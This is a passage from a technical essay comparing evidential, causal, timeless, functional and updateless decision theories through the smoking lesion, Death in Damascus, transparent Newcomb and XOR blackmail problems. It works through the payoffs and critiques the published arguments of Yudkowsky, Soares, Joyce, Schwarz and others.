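Yudkowsky argued for TDT with a different example because smoking really does cause cancer, and psychologists have found that people given a logical puzzle often follow common sense instead of the premises. In his version, people with a gene called CGTA are prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum helps, because the saliva it produces kills the bacteria responsible, and researchers suggest that natural selection has given carriers a tendency to chew. The proportions who die of abscesses before age 50 are as follows.

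| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points for carriers and by three for everyone else. Yet chewers as a group die far more often than non-chewers, because most chewers carry the gene. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Yudkowsky puts the overall death rates at 90% for chewers and 10% for non-chewers. These figures cannot be exact, because the death rate is only 89% even among chewers who carry the gene. If 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers carry the gene, the overall rates work out to about 85% and 15% using the table's figures.

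A simple EDT agent compares those two rates and avoids gum. A CDT agent assigns the same probability to carrying the gene whether or not she chews gum. If that probability is one half, her risk is 0.5 × 89 + 0.5 × 8 = 48.5% with gum and 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 11 = 55% without it, so she chews.

Yudkowsky says that a TDT agent also gives the causal answer, and his account of computations explains why. He distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply by three", from a computation, which is an algorithm with all its inputs filled in and so has the same output wherever and whenever it runs. A gene cannot change that output, any more than it can change the product of 678 and 987, but it can determine which computation someone's brain carries out, for example by giving her a taste for gum that enters her deliberation as an input.

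In a TDT agent's causal graph, the gene affects which computation produces her act, but the gene and the output of any given computation don't affect each other. When she supposes that her computation returns "chew", her probability of carrying the gene stays at one half. Like the CDT agent, she compares a 48.5% chance of dying if she chews with a 55% chance if she doesn't.

### What a UDT agent has to assume

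We have to derive UDT's verdict on the lesion from its rule, under which the agent conditions on what her program returns.

If the lesion gives people different desires, people with and without it run different programs. Dai's agent has access to her own source code, so she knows which program's output she is choosing. She evaluates that output using her prior, which gives a total probability of *p* to the worlds where a person with the lesion runs the program. Returning "smoke" gains $1,000 in those worlds, and her output makes no difference in the others, so smoking is again better by *p* × $1,000.

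This result depends on the lesion having the same probability under both suppositions, which conditioning doesn't guarantee. In the simpler version of the problem, where smoking is worth $1,000 to everyone, suppose that her mathematical intuition gives the lesion a probability of *s* if her program returns "smoke" and *t* if it returns "refrain". Refraining is then better by 980,000(*s* − *t*) − 1,000, which is the formula for simple EDT. She refrains if *s* exceeds *t* by slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point.

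If an agent knew the statistics about smokers but not which program she was running, learning that "my program, whichever it is, returns 'smoke'" would tell her as much about the lesion as lighting a cigarette would. A UDT agent smokes if she treats her program's output as a mathematical fact that is no evidence about the lesion. It is still disputed whether conditioning on logical facts can reliably work this way. An FDT agent avoids the difficulty by intervening on her output in a graph that has no arrow from it to the lesion.

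### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that an EDT agent who knows her own beliefs and desires will also smoke. Khan (2023) sets out Eells's argument in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Decision theories hold that agents act on their beliefs and desires, so a lesion can influence a choice only by influencing those. An agent who already knows what she believes and wants therefore learns nothing more about the lesion from her choice.

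In symbols, let C be the presence of the lesion, A the act of smoking, and T a complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells's premise is that once T is given, the lesion makes no further difference to the act:

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

If the agent is certain of T, she can drop it from both sides, which leaves P(A | C) = P(A | not-C). Independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A) as well. Her act is no longer evidence about the lesion, and therefore no longer evidence about cancer.

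For example, suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that 90% of those with it and 10% of those without it feel an urge to smoke. An agent who notices the urge before choosing becomes 90% sure that she has the lesion, and her chance of survival falls from 50% to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 10.8%. If smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, she values refraining at $108,000 and smoking at $109,000, so she smokes.

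The tickle defence takes its name from a thought experiment in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box. Once she has checked for the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money. Few agents have such a tickle, but Eells thought that they always have access to T, which philosophers call the "metatickle".

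Yudkowsky explains that Eells proposed an iterative process for agents who are poor at introspection. The agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about her motives, reconsiders in light of that evidence, and repeats these steps until her decision stops changing. Yudkowsky points out that her decision is not guaranteed to settle.

The defence also assumes that the lesion works only through beliefs and desires. Eells argued that the lesion would not change the agent's decision rule, because whatever had made her rational, such as her training, would overwhelm its influence. But if the lesion did incline people towards one decision theory over another, an EDT agent could know all her desires and still learn something about the lesion from how she reasoned, so she might refrain from smoking. Agents who follow the three newer theories would still smoke, provided that the UDT agent's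 probabilities match the map, because no output of their decision functions would alter the lesion.

### Why the defence also favours two-boxing

On the usual account, an EDT agent who uses the tickle defence takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor based the forecast on the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent knows them, the choice gives the agent no further evidence about the forecast, so the dominance argument applies. Eells accepted this result, and Yudkowsky notes that it counted in the defence's favour at the time, because most decision theorists thought two-boxing was rational.

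In later work that fills in the steps, the philosopher Simon Huttegger has the agent learn T by deliberating, instead of assuming that she knows it from the start. Her probability of choosing an act rises while that act has the higher expected utility, and these changes give her new evidence. Khan finds that in Newcomb's problem this process always ends in two-boxing, however the tickle operates.

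Yudkowsky's example of two calculators suggests a reason for doubt, although he does not use it for this purpose. The calculators' displays stay correlated even for an observer who has inspected both machines. Similarly, an agent may know all her beliefs and desires without yet knowing what her decision function will return given them as inputs. If the predictor has already worked this out, her choice remains evidence about the forecast until she works it out too. The lesion does no such calculation, so an EDT agent who reasoned this way could smoke and still take one box. However, she would be relying on the same feature of the predictor that FDT agents rely on.

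### Ratification

Jeffrey repairs EDT without mentioning common causes by requiring that an act be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent has decided on it. As Khan puts it, the agent should maximise news value as she expects to estimate it after the decision, not as she estimates it now.

To apply this test, we have to separate deciding from acting. Suppose deciding to smoke makes the agent 80% sure that she has the lesion, deciding to refrain makes her 20% sure, and carrying out either decision adds no evidence. The values are then as follows.

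| What she has decided | Chance of survival | Value of refraining | Value of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| To refrain | 79.4% | $794,000 | $795,000 |
| To smoke | 20.6% | $206,000 | $207,000 |

Only smoking is ratifiable, because an agent who has decided to smoke has no reason to change her mind, whereas one who has decided to refrain would do better to smoke. An agent who just compared $794,000 with $207,000 would be comparing figures from two different states of knowledge, and refraining is not the better act in either.

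By the same test, only two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent who has decided on either act expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes than from taking one.

Ratification therefore lets EDT give the answer that most people want in the smoking lesion problem, but EDT then no longer gives the answer that evidential theorists had usually defended in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky says that, ideally, a version of the tickle defence would let an agent chew the gum and also take only the closed box. Using the defence in the smoking lesion problem but not in Newcomb's would achieve this, but a decision theorist would want a reason for treating the two differently, which the newer theories' notion of dependence supplies.

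### When the agent notices the urge

The urge to smoke is an observation, and it changes an evidential agent's choice. TDT and FDT treat observations differently, but the urge doesn't make them disagree, because it meets both conditions for a harmless observation.

The agent's policy doesn't affect whether she feels the urge, which depends only on whether she has the lesion and on chance. Once she feels it, her payoff depends on how she responds, not on what she would have done without the urge. No one has predicted her response or rewarded her for it.

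We can check this with the figures used for the tickle defence. Let smoking be worth $1,000 to an agent who feels the urge and −$1 to one who doesn't. An agent without the urge has a 10% probability of having the lesion, so her chance of survival is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.2%.

Agents following TDT, published FDT and UDT1.1 all smoke when they feel the urge. The TDT agent conditions on the urge and compares $109,000 for smoking with $108,000 for refraining. The FDT agent also counts the possibility that she might not have felt the urge. If she would have refrained in that case, it adds 0.5 × $892,000 = $446,000 to the values of both smoking and refraining, so she compares $500,500 with $500,000. The UDT1.1 agent finds that the best policy is to smoke if she feels the urge and refrain if she doesn't, which is also worth $500,500.

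### Whether the problem makes sense

After working through the problem, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "badly confused". They say they discuss it only for its historical significance, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it. One of their reasons comes from Eells, who objected that a full statement of the problem requires agents to choose without knowing their own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is contrived. In their own model, the agent calculates with a utility function that she can't identify.

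Their other reason is that if a simple EDT agent lives among people who reason as she does, none of them smoke, so smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion. Her belief in the correlation can be accurate only if she lives among people who use a different decision procedure and does not know that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the problem is even more unfair to EDT than philosophers generally suppose.

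A further difficulty with the two-utility model is that agents' beliefs about smoking can become false once everyone acts on them. Suppose everyone is a simple EDT agent who can't identify her own desires. If they all believe that smoking is no evidence of the lesion, those who like smoking will smoke and the rest will refrain, which makes smoking a sure sign of the lesion. If they come to believe that, they will all refrain. The few who then smoke by accident will be no more likely than anyone else to have the lesion, so smoking will again be no evidence of it.

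Yudkowsky asks a similar question about his own example: how could the correlation arise in a population of causal decision theorists? If they had all read the mortality table, they would all chew gum, and chewing would not be evidence about anyone's genes. The people in the study presumably chose whether to chew for other reasons, before anyone had published the table. An agent who has read it is choosing on different grounds, so a sensible evidential agent would want to know what chewing indicates among people who have also read it, which the original study doesn't show.

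These objections weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, because that reply uses the smoking lesion as independent evidence against EDT. If the smoking lesion stipulates that EDT agents have false beliefs and cannot examine their own desires, it is poor evidence that EDT is irrational. At most, it counts against simple EDT, since an evidential theorist who accepts the tickle defence can agree that the agent should smoke.

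The problem is still useful for comparing the rules themselves. Given the same probabilities, the simple EDT formula returns "refrain" and the TDT and FDT formulas return "smoke", whether or not anyone could come to hold those probabilities. It also provides an answer to the reasonable suspicion that followers of the newer theories take one box merely because one-boxers tend to be rich, since an agent who reasoned like that would also give up smoking. But the smoking lesion gives no reason to prefer the newer theories to CDT, whose followers also smoke, or to prefer one of the newer theories to another.

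Yudkowsky and Soares turn to other problems for a better case against EDT, including a blackmail case in which they argue that neither the tickle defence nor ratification helps. In the simplest problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up in hospital. If a simple EDT agent believes that she almost always takes the $1, she will regard taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, leaving her $900 worse off. She therefore takes the $1, and her belief about herself is accurate.

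An agent following any of the three newer theories takes the $100. She gets the amount her function returns unless a ray strikes, which happens with probability *e*. The chance of needing the check-up is *e* whichever amount it returns, so returning "$100" is better by 99(1 − 2*e*) dollars. A UDT agent can reach this answer even though she conditions, because a ray changes what her body does and not what her program returns.

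## Death in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, CDT again disagrees with the three newer theories, while simple EDT agrees with them. Here, unlike in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent who thinks about what she is going to do keeps finding a reason to do the opposite.

Gibbard and Harper popularised the problem in 1978 with a story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

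Yudkowsky and Soares turn the story into a decision problem. Death works from an appointment book, which lists who will die, when and where. He predicts people's behaviour perfectly and has already made tomorrow's entries. The agent dies if she is in the city listed for her. Otherwise she survives, which is worth $1,000,000 to her. Fleeing costs $1,000, since most people would rather spend their last night with their families than travelling.

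| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

### Why the three theories stay

In an FDT agent's model, both her act and the entry in Death's appointment book depend on the output of her decision function. If the output is "stay", Death goes to Damascus and she gets $0. If it is "flee", Death goes to Aleppo and she loses $1,000, so she stays. Both FDT papers give this verdict, but we have to derive it for TDT and UDT from their rules. TDT and UDT agents compare the same two payoffs if they use the same model and if hearing Death's warning doesn't affect the comparison.

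A simple EDT agent conditions on her act, gets the same figures, and also stays. Refined versions of EDT are less predictable. Khan finds that on Huttegger's model of deliberation, the result depends on how the tickle operates, and on one plausible account the agent may finish deliberating without choosing either city.

If Death is right with probability *r* whichever city the agent chooses, staying is worth $1,000,000(1 − *r*) and fleeing is worth $1,000 less, so staying is better however accurate he is. This could change if his accuracy differed between people who stay and people who flee. If he is right about 99% of those who stay and 98% of those who flee, staying is worth $10,000 and fleeing $19,000, and agents following any of the three theories should flee.

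### Why a causal agent cannot settle

A CDT agent treats Death's destination as fixed, but she doesn't know what it is. Let *p* be her probability that she will stay. Because Death never errs, *p* is also her probability that he will be in Damascus. She values her options as follows:

- staying: 1,000,000(1 − *p*)
- fleeing: 1,000,000*p* − 1,000

Suppose she is 90% sure she will stay. Staying then looks worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so she prefers to flee. But once she notices this preference, she has to revise *p*. If she becomes 90% sure she will flee, staying looks worth $900,000 and fleeing $99,000, so she prefers to stay. She doesn't have this difficulty in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whatever she expects to do.

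Yudkowsky and Soares describe four ways the loop could end. She could deceive herself about where she is going. She could keep changing her mind until Death arrives, or stop after some number of rounds and act on her latest preference. Or she could leave the choice to a process that Death can predict but she can't, and hold beliefs about it that give her no reason to revise them.

Her beliefs are stable in this way when the two options look equally good:

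1,000,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000,000*p* − 1,000

This gives *p* = 0.5005. She must be slightly more confident of staying than of fleeing, because the extra chance of meeting Death in Damascus has to offset the $1,000 cost of the journey. Each option then looks worth $499,500.

Skyrms's model of deliberation shows how she might get there. In one version, the agent multiplies her probability for each act by its expected utility, then divides by the average expected utility of all her acts, weighted by their probabilities. We measure utilities from the worst outcome, which adds $1,000 to every figure. If she starts 90% sure of staying, staying is worth $101,000, fleeing $900,000 and the average $180,900. Her new probability of staying is 0.9 × 101,000 ÷ 180,900, or about 50.25%. One more round brings it to 50.05%, where it remains.

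### Arntzenius and Joyce on the balance point

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius argues that it is irrational to make a decision knowing that one will regret it. A CDT agent in Damascus can't avoid this, because as soon as she decides on one city, she would rather go to the other. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) proposes that she make a "mixed decision". Arntzenius borrows the term from game theory but gives it an unusual meaning, which is only that the agent ends her deliberation with particular probabilities for her own acts. If she is rational, further thought gives her no reason to change these probabilities. Arntzenius shows that such probabilities exist as long as there are finitely many acts and situations and the agent revises her beliefs without sudden jumps.

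Arntzenius's theory requires the agent in Death in Damascus to finish deliberating 50.05% confident that she will stay, but it doesn't specify whether she should stay. He admits that it is odd for his theory to evaluate an agent's beliefs about her acts and not the acts themselves. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many such cases Arntzenius's proposal also relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility. Plommer tentatively prefers a solution by James Joyce.

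Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, denies that CDT needs amending. He compares an agent who acts on her first calculation to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at one she already holds. Looking has no downside and tells her more about what her choice is likely to cause. Likewise, an agent's own leanings are readily available evidence about where Death will be, so CDT already requires her to take them into account before she acts. Once she has done so, she is at the balance point, where both options have the same expected utility. Joyce says she may then choose either one, or decide by tossing a coin of any bias.

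Joyce accepts that the agent will regret whatever she does. In his view, though, a future regret matters only if it changes her current expected utilities, and those already reflect how likely each regret is to be warranted. He develops this argument for cases in which the agent's choice is imperfect evidence, so her regret might be mistaken. When Death is a perfect predictor, her regret can't be mistaken, because she knows in advance that whichever city she chooses, the other would have been safe. Joyce nevertheless counts Death in Damascus among the cases in which any act is permissible.

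If he is right, a CDT agent may stay every time and lose nothing. To show that CDT costs her money, Soares and Levinstein must therefore also assume that she chooses by a mental coin toss whose odds match her beliefs. They argue that a rational agent's beliefs should fit her record, so if she always finishes deliberating 50.05% confident that she will stay, she should stay in about 50.05% of such cases. An agent who always stayed would have good reason to expect to stay, which would make fleeing look better to her.

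On this assumption, she flees 49.95% of the time and wastes $499.50 on average. MIRI goes further, claiming that a CDT agent will give up arbitrary amounts of utility in a pointless flight. This is an exaggeration. If fleeing costs *c* and survival is worth M, the balance point is

*p* = (1 + *c*/M) ÷ 2

The agent flees less often as the price of fleeing rises, and never flees once the price reaches the value of her life. Her average loss is greatest when fleeing costs $500,000. She then flees a quarter of the time and loses $125,000 on average, without gaining anything by it.

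### The random coin

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a harder test for CDT. Someone offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1, and she will stay if it lands heads and flee if it lands tails. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. (Yudkowsky and Soares set their original problem in a deterministic world, so the offer requires a change to the story.)

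With the coin, the agent has an even chance of survival wherever Death goes. Its expected value is

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = $499,499

Without the coin, an agent following any of the three theories can expect at best $0, so she buys it and would have paid up to $499,500. She must also be someone who follows the result of the toss, because if she would ignore tails to save the $1,000 fare, Death could foresee that she would stay. A simple EDT agent also buys the coin.

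A CDT agent declines the offer. She values the coin at the average of the values she assigns to staying and fleeing, minus the $1. That average is $499,500 whatever *p* is, and it can't exceed the larger of the two values, so she always values at least one of the cities above the coin. At the balance point, she values both exactly $1 above it. Yudkowsky and Soares value her mental coin toss at $500,500, but this leaves out the cost of fleeing. With the correct figure of $499,500, she still declines.

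If asked, she would agree that she is certain to die if she chooses a city herself, and that the coin would give her an even chance of surviving. But her formula evaluates each city with Death's destination held fixed, so these beliefs don't affect the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares call her refusal of the coin "wildly irrational", and Soares and Levinstein doubt that even committed causal theorists would turn it down.

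### The causal theorist's reply

Wolfgang Schwarz defends CDT in *Dicing with death*. If deliberation leaves an agent undecided, something else has to break the tie, and Schwarz points out that the result depends on whether Death can foresee that too. He supposes that survival is worth 10, fleeing is free and the coin costs a small fee *d*. If CDT requires the agent to remain undecided, the average payoffs are as follows.

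| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the first two cases, the CDT agent does better because she is undecided and a random tie-break chooses for her. An agent following one of the newer theories would also want to leave the choice to the tie-break, if her decision function could return that as an output.

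Ahmed's objection depends on the third case. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision in that case, and that no decision or state of indecision is stable. An agent who remains undecided is certain to die, so any definite choice looks better to her than staying undecided. But she can't settle on a city, for the reasons already given, or on buying the coin. If she were sure of buying it, she would think Death equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to one of them would seem to offer the same chance of survival without the fee.

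Schwarz calls this a little awkward. He suggests that decision theory may give no recommendation in such a case, or that CDT may need an extra rule for ranking unstable states. If the agent ranks them by the overall expected utility of being in each state, deciding to buy the coin ranks highest. A causal theorist who adopted that rule could therefore accept the offer. Soares and Levinstein also allow that some version of CDT might accept it.

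He questions whether buying the coin is as obviously right as Ahmed assumes. Suppose the agent must give up her arms to buy it. If she is confident that she will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo seems to give her a fair chance of surviving with her arms intact. People may favour the coin only because they assume that some option must be rational and see that choosing either city is not.

An FDT agent would answer that going straight to Aleppo offers no chance, because if her function had returned "Aleppo", Death would be there. A causal theorist will reject this for the same reason she rejects the FDT agent's figures in Newcomb's problem. Joyce makes a related complaint that EDT judges each act from a different state of belief instead of judging them all by what the agent now thinks. The comparison between $0 and −$1,000 is open to the same complaint, since the first figure is calculated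 with Death in Damascus and the second with him in Aleppo. Functional theorists accept that description and say that Death's destination does vary with her function's output.

However, the causal theorist loses a defence she has in Newcomb's problem, where she can say that two-boxers end up poorer because the million was never available to them. In Damascus, one of the two cities is always safe. Half of the agents who buy the coin survive, though they have no better opportunities than those who refuse it. The coin case is therefore stronger evidence against CDT than Newcomb's problem, at least for anyone who finds that defence of two-boxing persuasive.

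### Olympus and other variants

Soares and Levinstein designed another variant, Death on Olympus, to show that even versions of CDT that might buy the coin can go wrong. The agent's life is now worth $1,000 and the journey to Aleppo is free. For $1,001, she can climb Mount Olympus instead. If she dies there, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
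|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

An FDT agent expects $0 in either city and $500 on the mountain, because Death will be wherever she goes. She therefore climbs, as do agents following TDT, UDT and simple EDT. For a CDT agent, climbing is causally dominated because it is worse than both alternatives in every column, so she rules it out before considering stability. Soares and Levinstein say that every standard version of CDT must do the same.

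A causal theorist who relies on dominance in Newcomb's problem will probably accept this result too. One who prefers Spencer and Wells's argument for two-boxing is freer to reject it, because that argument doesn't apply to either Damascus or Aleppo. Whichever city an agent supposes she will choose, she concludes that she would do better in the other.

Instability can also arise without a predictor. In Joyce's main example, from the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. One person in five has a lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. Most people with the lesion choose to shoot, and few people without it do. Shooters with the lesion always miss, and the others always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and holding fire 0. Leaning towards shooting makes a CDT agent suspect that she has the lesion, which makes shooting look worse. Her deliberation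 settles when she thinks the lesion is 25% likely, because shooting then has an expected value of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0, the same as holding fire.

FDT's answer depends on details missing from the story. Soares and Levinstein point out that the map can't have an arrow from the lesion to the function's output, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's chewing-gum gene can't change what a computation returns. In their version, some people are hard-wired to shoot or to hold fire whatever FDT recommends, and the lesion affects how likely each kind of wiring is. When the agent's function does control her act, she still has a 20% chance of having the lesion. Shooting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so an FDT agent shoots.

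Soares and Levinstein criticise CDT for sometimes letting agents who follow it shoot when shooters nearly always miss, then explain that in their version, the shooters' poor record comes from factors outside FDT's control. But Joyce's theory gives the same answer in this version, since he too holds that an agent should shoot if her leaning towards shooting gives her no evidence about the lesion.

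Soares and Levinstein treat another of Egan's examples differently. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. They assume that being a psychopath consists partly in what a person would do, so they draw an arrow from the function's output to that trait. An FDT agent who supposes that she presses the button must therefore also suppose that she is a psychopath, so she doesn't press it.

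### Why Death's warning is harmless

Before the agent chooses, Death tells her that he is coming for her. A TDT agent conditions on this warning, but an agent following the published version of FDT does not, so we need to check that the warning meets both conditions for a harmless observation.

The first condition holds if the agent's name would be in Death's book, and he would warn her, whether her policy is to stay or to flee. The second holds if Death's entry for a person he has warned depends only on how she will respond to the warning, and not on what she would have done without it. The two FDT papers don't state all of this, but it is the natural reading of their versions of the problem.

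Suppose Death flips a fair coin to decide whether to warn her, and correctly predicts where she will go in either case. A TDT agent who has heard the warning compares $0 for staying with −$1,000 for fleeing. An FDT agent halves both figures and adds the same constant to each for the case in which Death says nothing, so staying is still better by $500. A UDT1.1 agent finds that the best policy is to stay whether or not Death warns her.

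A message can easily fail the first condition. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who sends her letter only if she expects the victim to pay, so whether the letter arrives depends on the victim's policy. Gibbard and Harper's story also contains such an observation. Death looks surprised to see the man in Damascus because Death's book lists Aleppo, and it lists Aleppo because the man is going to flee there. If the man had understood the look, he would have learned Death's prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares leave the look out, so their agent hears only a warning, which Death could give regardless of which city was in his book.

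## Adding an observation that makes the theories disagree

To make TDT, FDT and UDT disagree, we need an observation that fails one of the two conditions for being harmless, both of which Death's warning meets. Making the closed box in Newcomb's problem transparent fails the first condition, because what the agent sees then depends on what she would do. A coin toss can fail the second, if her payoff on heads depends on what she would have done on tails.

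### Two transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares take the transparent version of Newcomb's problem from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. The first box holds $1,000 as before. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in the second box if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that both boxes are full. The agent sees that both are full.

An FDT agent's map contains one output for a full second box, F(full), and another for an empty one, F(empty). The predictor's forecast depends only on F(full). Let *q* be the agent's probability that she would take both boxes if the second were empty, which would earn her $1,000. Her two options at a full box are then worth

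- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000*q* = 990,000 + 10*q*
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000*q* = 10,010 + 990*q*

Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00", but the error doesn't affect the verdict. Even if *q* is 1, one-boxing is worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. So the agent takes the $1,000,000 and leaves the $1,000, although she can see both.

A UDT1.1 agent reaches the same choice by comparing policies.

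| On seeing the second box full | On seeing it empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

An agent who conditions on seeing a full box considers only cases in which the second box contains $1,000,000, so she values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares give these figures for CDT and EDT. Hintze's reconstructed formula for TDT and the updateful reading of FDT yield the same figures, so agents who follow either take both boxes.

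The first condition fails because the agent has a 99% chance of seeing a full box if she would leave the $1,000 and a 1% chance if she would take it. If she updates on what she sees, her comparison no longer includes that difference. The recommendation therefore depends on whether she updates, and not on whether she chooses between acts or policies. Published FDT varies a single output and UDT1.1 varies the whole policy, but both recommend leaving the $1,000.

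The sum that Yudkowsky and Soares work out for this problem includes the cases where the box is empty, as their general formula requires. However, the expression they print before it includes "OBS = full", which would suggest an updateful calculation.

### Updating before or after supposing

If the predictor never errs, the updateful sum can't be calculated, because supposing that F(full) is "two-box" gives a full box a probability of zero, and an agent following the TDT formula can't condition on seeing one. The $1,001,000 is then the payoff in an impossible event of the kind that Yudkowsky criticises CDT agents for imagining, in which an exact simulation of the agent leaves the $1,000 but the agent, given the same input, takes it.

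If the agent ignores options to which she can't assign a value, as EDT agents do in Yudkowsky and Soares's account, only one-boxing remains. But if the predictor errs even once in a billion cases, two-boxing has a value again, $1,001,000. The choice under this formula would therefore depend on whether an error is impossible or merely very unlikely.

The verdict also conflicts with Yudkowsky's own account of TDT. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves but CDT and EDT do not. In it, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if the driver expects to be paid $1,000 on arrival. The rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, but once she has arrived, the driver can't make her pay. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as exactly equivalent to the problem with transparent boxes. Under the reconstructed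 formula, an agent who has reached the city refuses to pay, because refusing leaves her $1,000 better off.

Reversing the order of the steps in the reconstructed formula could reconcile the claim with a theory that updates. The agent would first update on what she has seen and then suppose a different output, which is how Pearl evaluates claims about what would have happened in a particular case. The formula in *Ingredients* is based on what each output would lead to given the "rest of universe", and that doesn't clearly exclude the reversed order.

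Suppose the agent initially thought that, if she saw a full box, she was equally likely to take one box or both. Seeing a full box makes her 99% sure that the predictor forecast her correctly. She keeps that belief while she supposes that F(full) is "two-box" and recalculates everything that depends on F(full). If the predictor forecasts correctly, the box would have been empty and she would have seen it empty. Her expected payoffs are the same as the FDT agent's, so she leaves the $1,000. In the hitchhiker's case, she would similarly reason that if her function returned "refuse", she would still be in the desert.

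Under this version of TDT, the agent's choice depends on how likely she previously thought she was to leave the $1,000. If she had put the chance below about 1%, she would see a full box as a sign that the predictor had made a mistake, and she would take both boxes.

### A letter about termites

The order also matters in XOR blackmail, a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter, which asks for $1,000 and explains the whole setup, in exactly two cases: the house is sound and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the house is infested and she will not pay.

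Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. Under published FDT, refusing costs the agent 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000 on average. Paying costs her the same $10,000 plus 0.99 × 1,000 = $990, because she receives the letter and pays whenever the house is sound. So she refuses. UDT gives the same answer if its probabilities match the map. A CDT agent refuses as well, because paying doesn't get rid of termites.

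However, an agent who follows the reconstructed TDT formula pays. If her function returns "pay" and a letter has come, the house must be sound, so she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse" and a letter has come, the house must be infested, so she loses $1,000,000. A simple EDT agent also pays, for the same reason. But an agent refuses if she updates on the letter before she supposes an output, because she forms an opinion about the termites from the letter, holds it fixed while she considers each output, and sees that paying does not affect the termites.

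### Whether to leave money in plain sight

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that leaving a visible $1,000 looks strange, but they defend it partly by appeal to the value of information. Economists generally hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, yet a simple EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes. If she wears one and the predictor forecasts what she will do blindfolded, she takes one box and can expect $990,000. If she can see, she takes both boxes whatever they contain, so the predictor usually leaves the second box empty and she can expect $11,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold.

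The same figures apply to a TDT agent who follows the reconstructed formula. She takes one box when she can't see inside the second and both when she can, so she has the same reason to avoid looking. An agent who follows published FDT has no reason to use the blindfold.

Followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they had enough warning. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if it is rational to make that commitment, it is rational to act predictably as if one had made it. Schwarz objects that the usual case for binding oneself to one-box assumes that the disposition makes a difference only in Newcomb problems, where it is profitable. He denies that we can assume this, because an agent who doesn't know which problems she will face can't judge a disposition by one of them.

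In William MacAskill's higher-stakes example, the agent can see a live bomb in the left-hand box. The right-hand box is safe, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected the agent to go right. Suppose the agent counts burning to death as a loss of a trillion dollars. A policy of going left even on seeing a bomb then costs the agent a trillionth of a dollar on average, because the predictor would almost never put a bomb there. A policy of going right costs almost exactly $100. Under published FDT, an agent who sees the bomb should therefore take the left-hand box and die.

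A functional theorist can reply that agents with this policy hardly ever see a bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that, in the transparent-box problem, agents who would take both boxes on seeing the large one full nearly always find it empty. This explains why the policy is good to have, but it doesn't help the rare agent about whom the predictor was wrong, and MacAskill's objection is about what that agent should do.

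### Counterfactual mugging

In the problems so far, changing the order of the steps can bring a TDT agent back into agreement with published FDT. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed on LessWrong in 2009, the theories disagree whichever order the agent uses.

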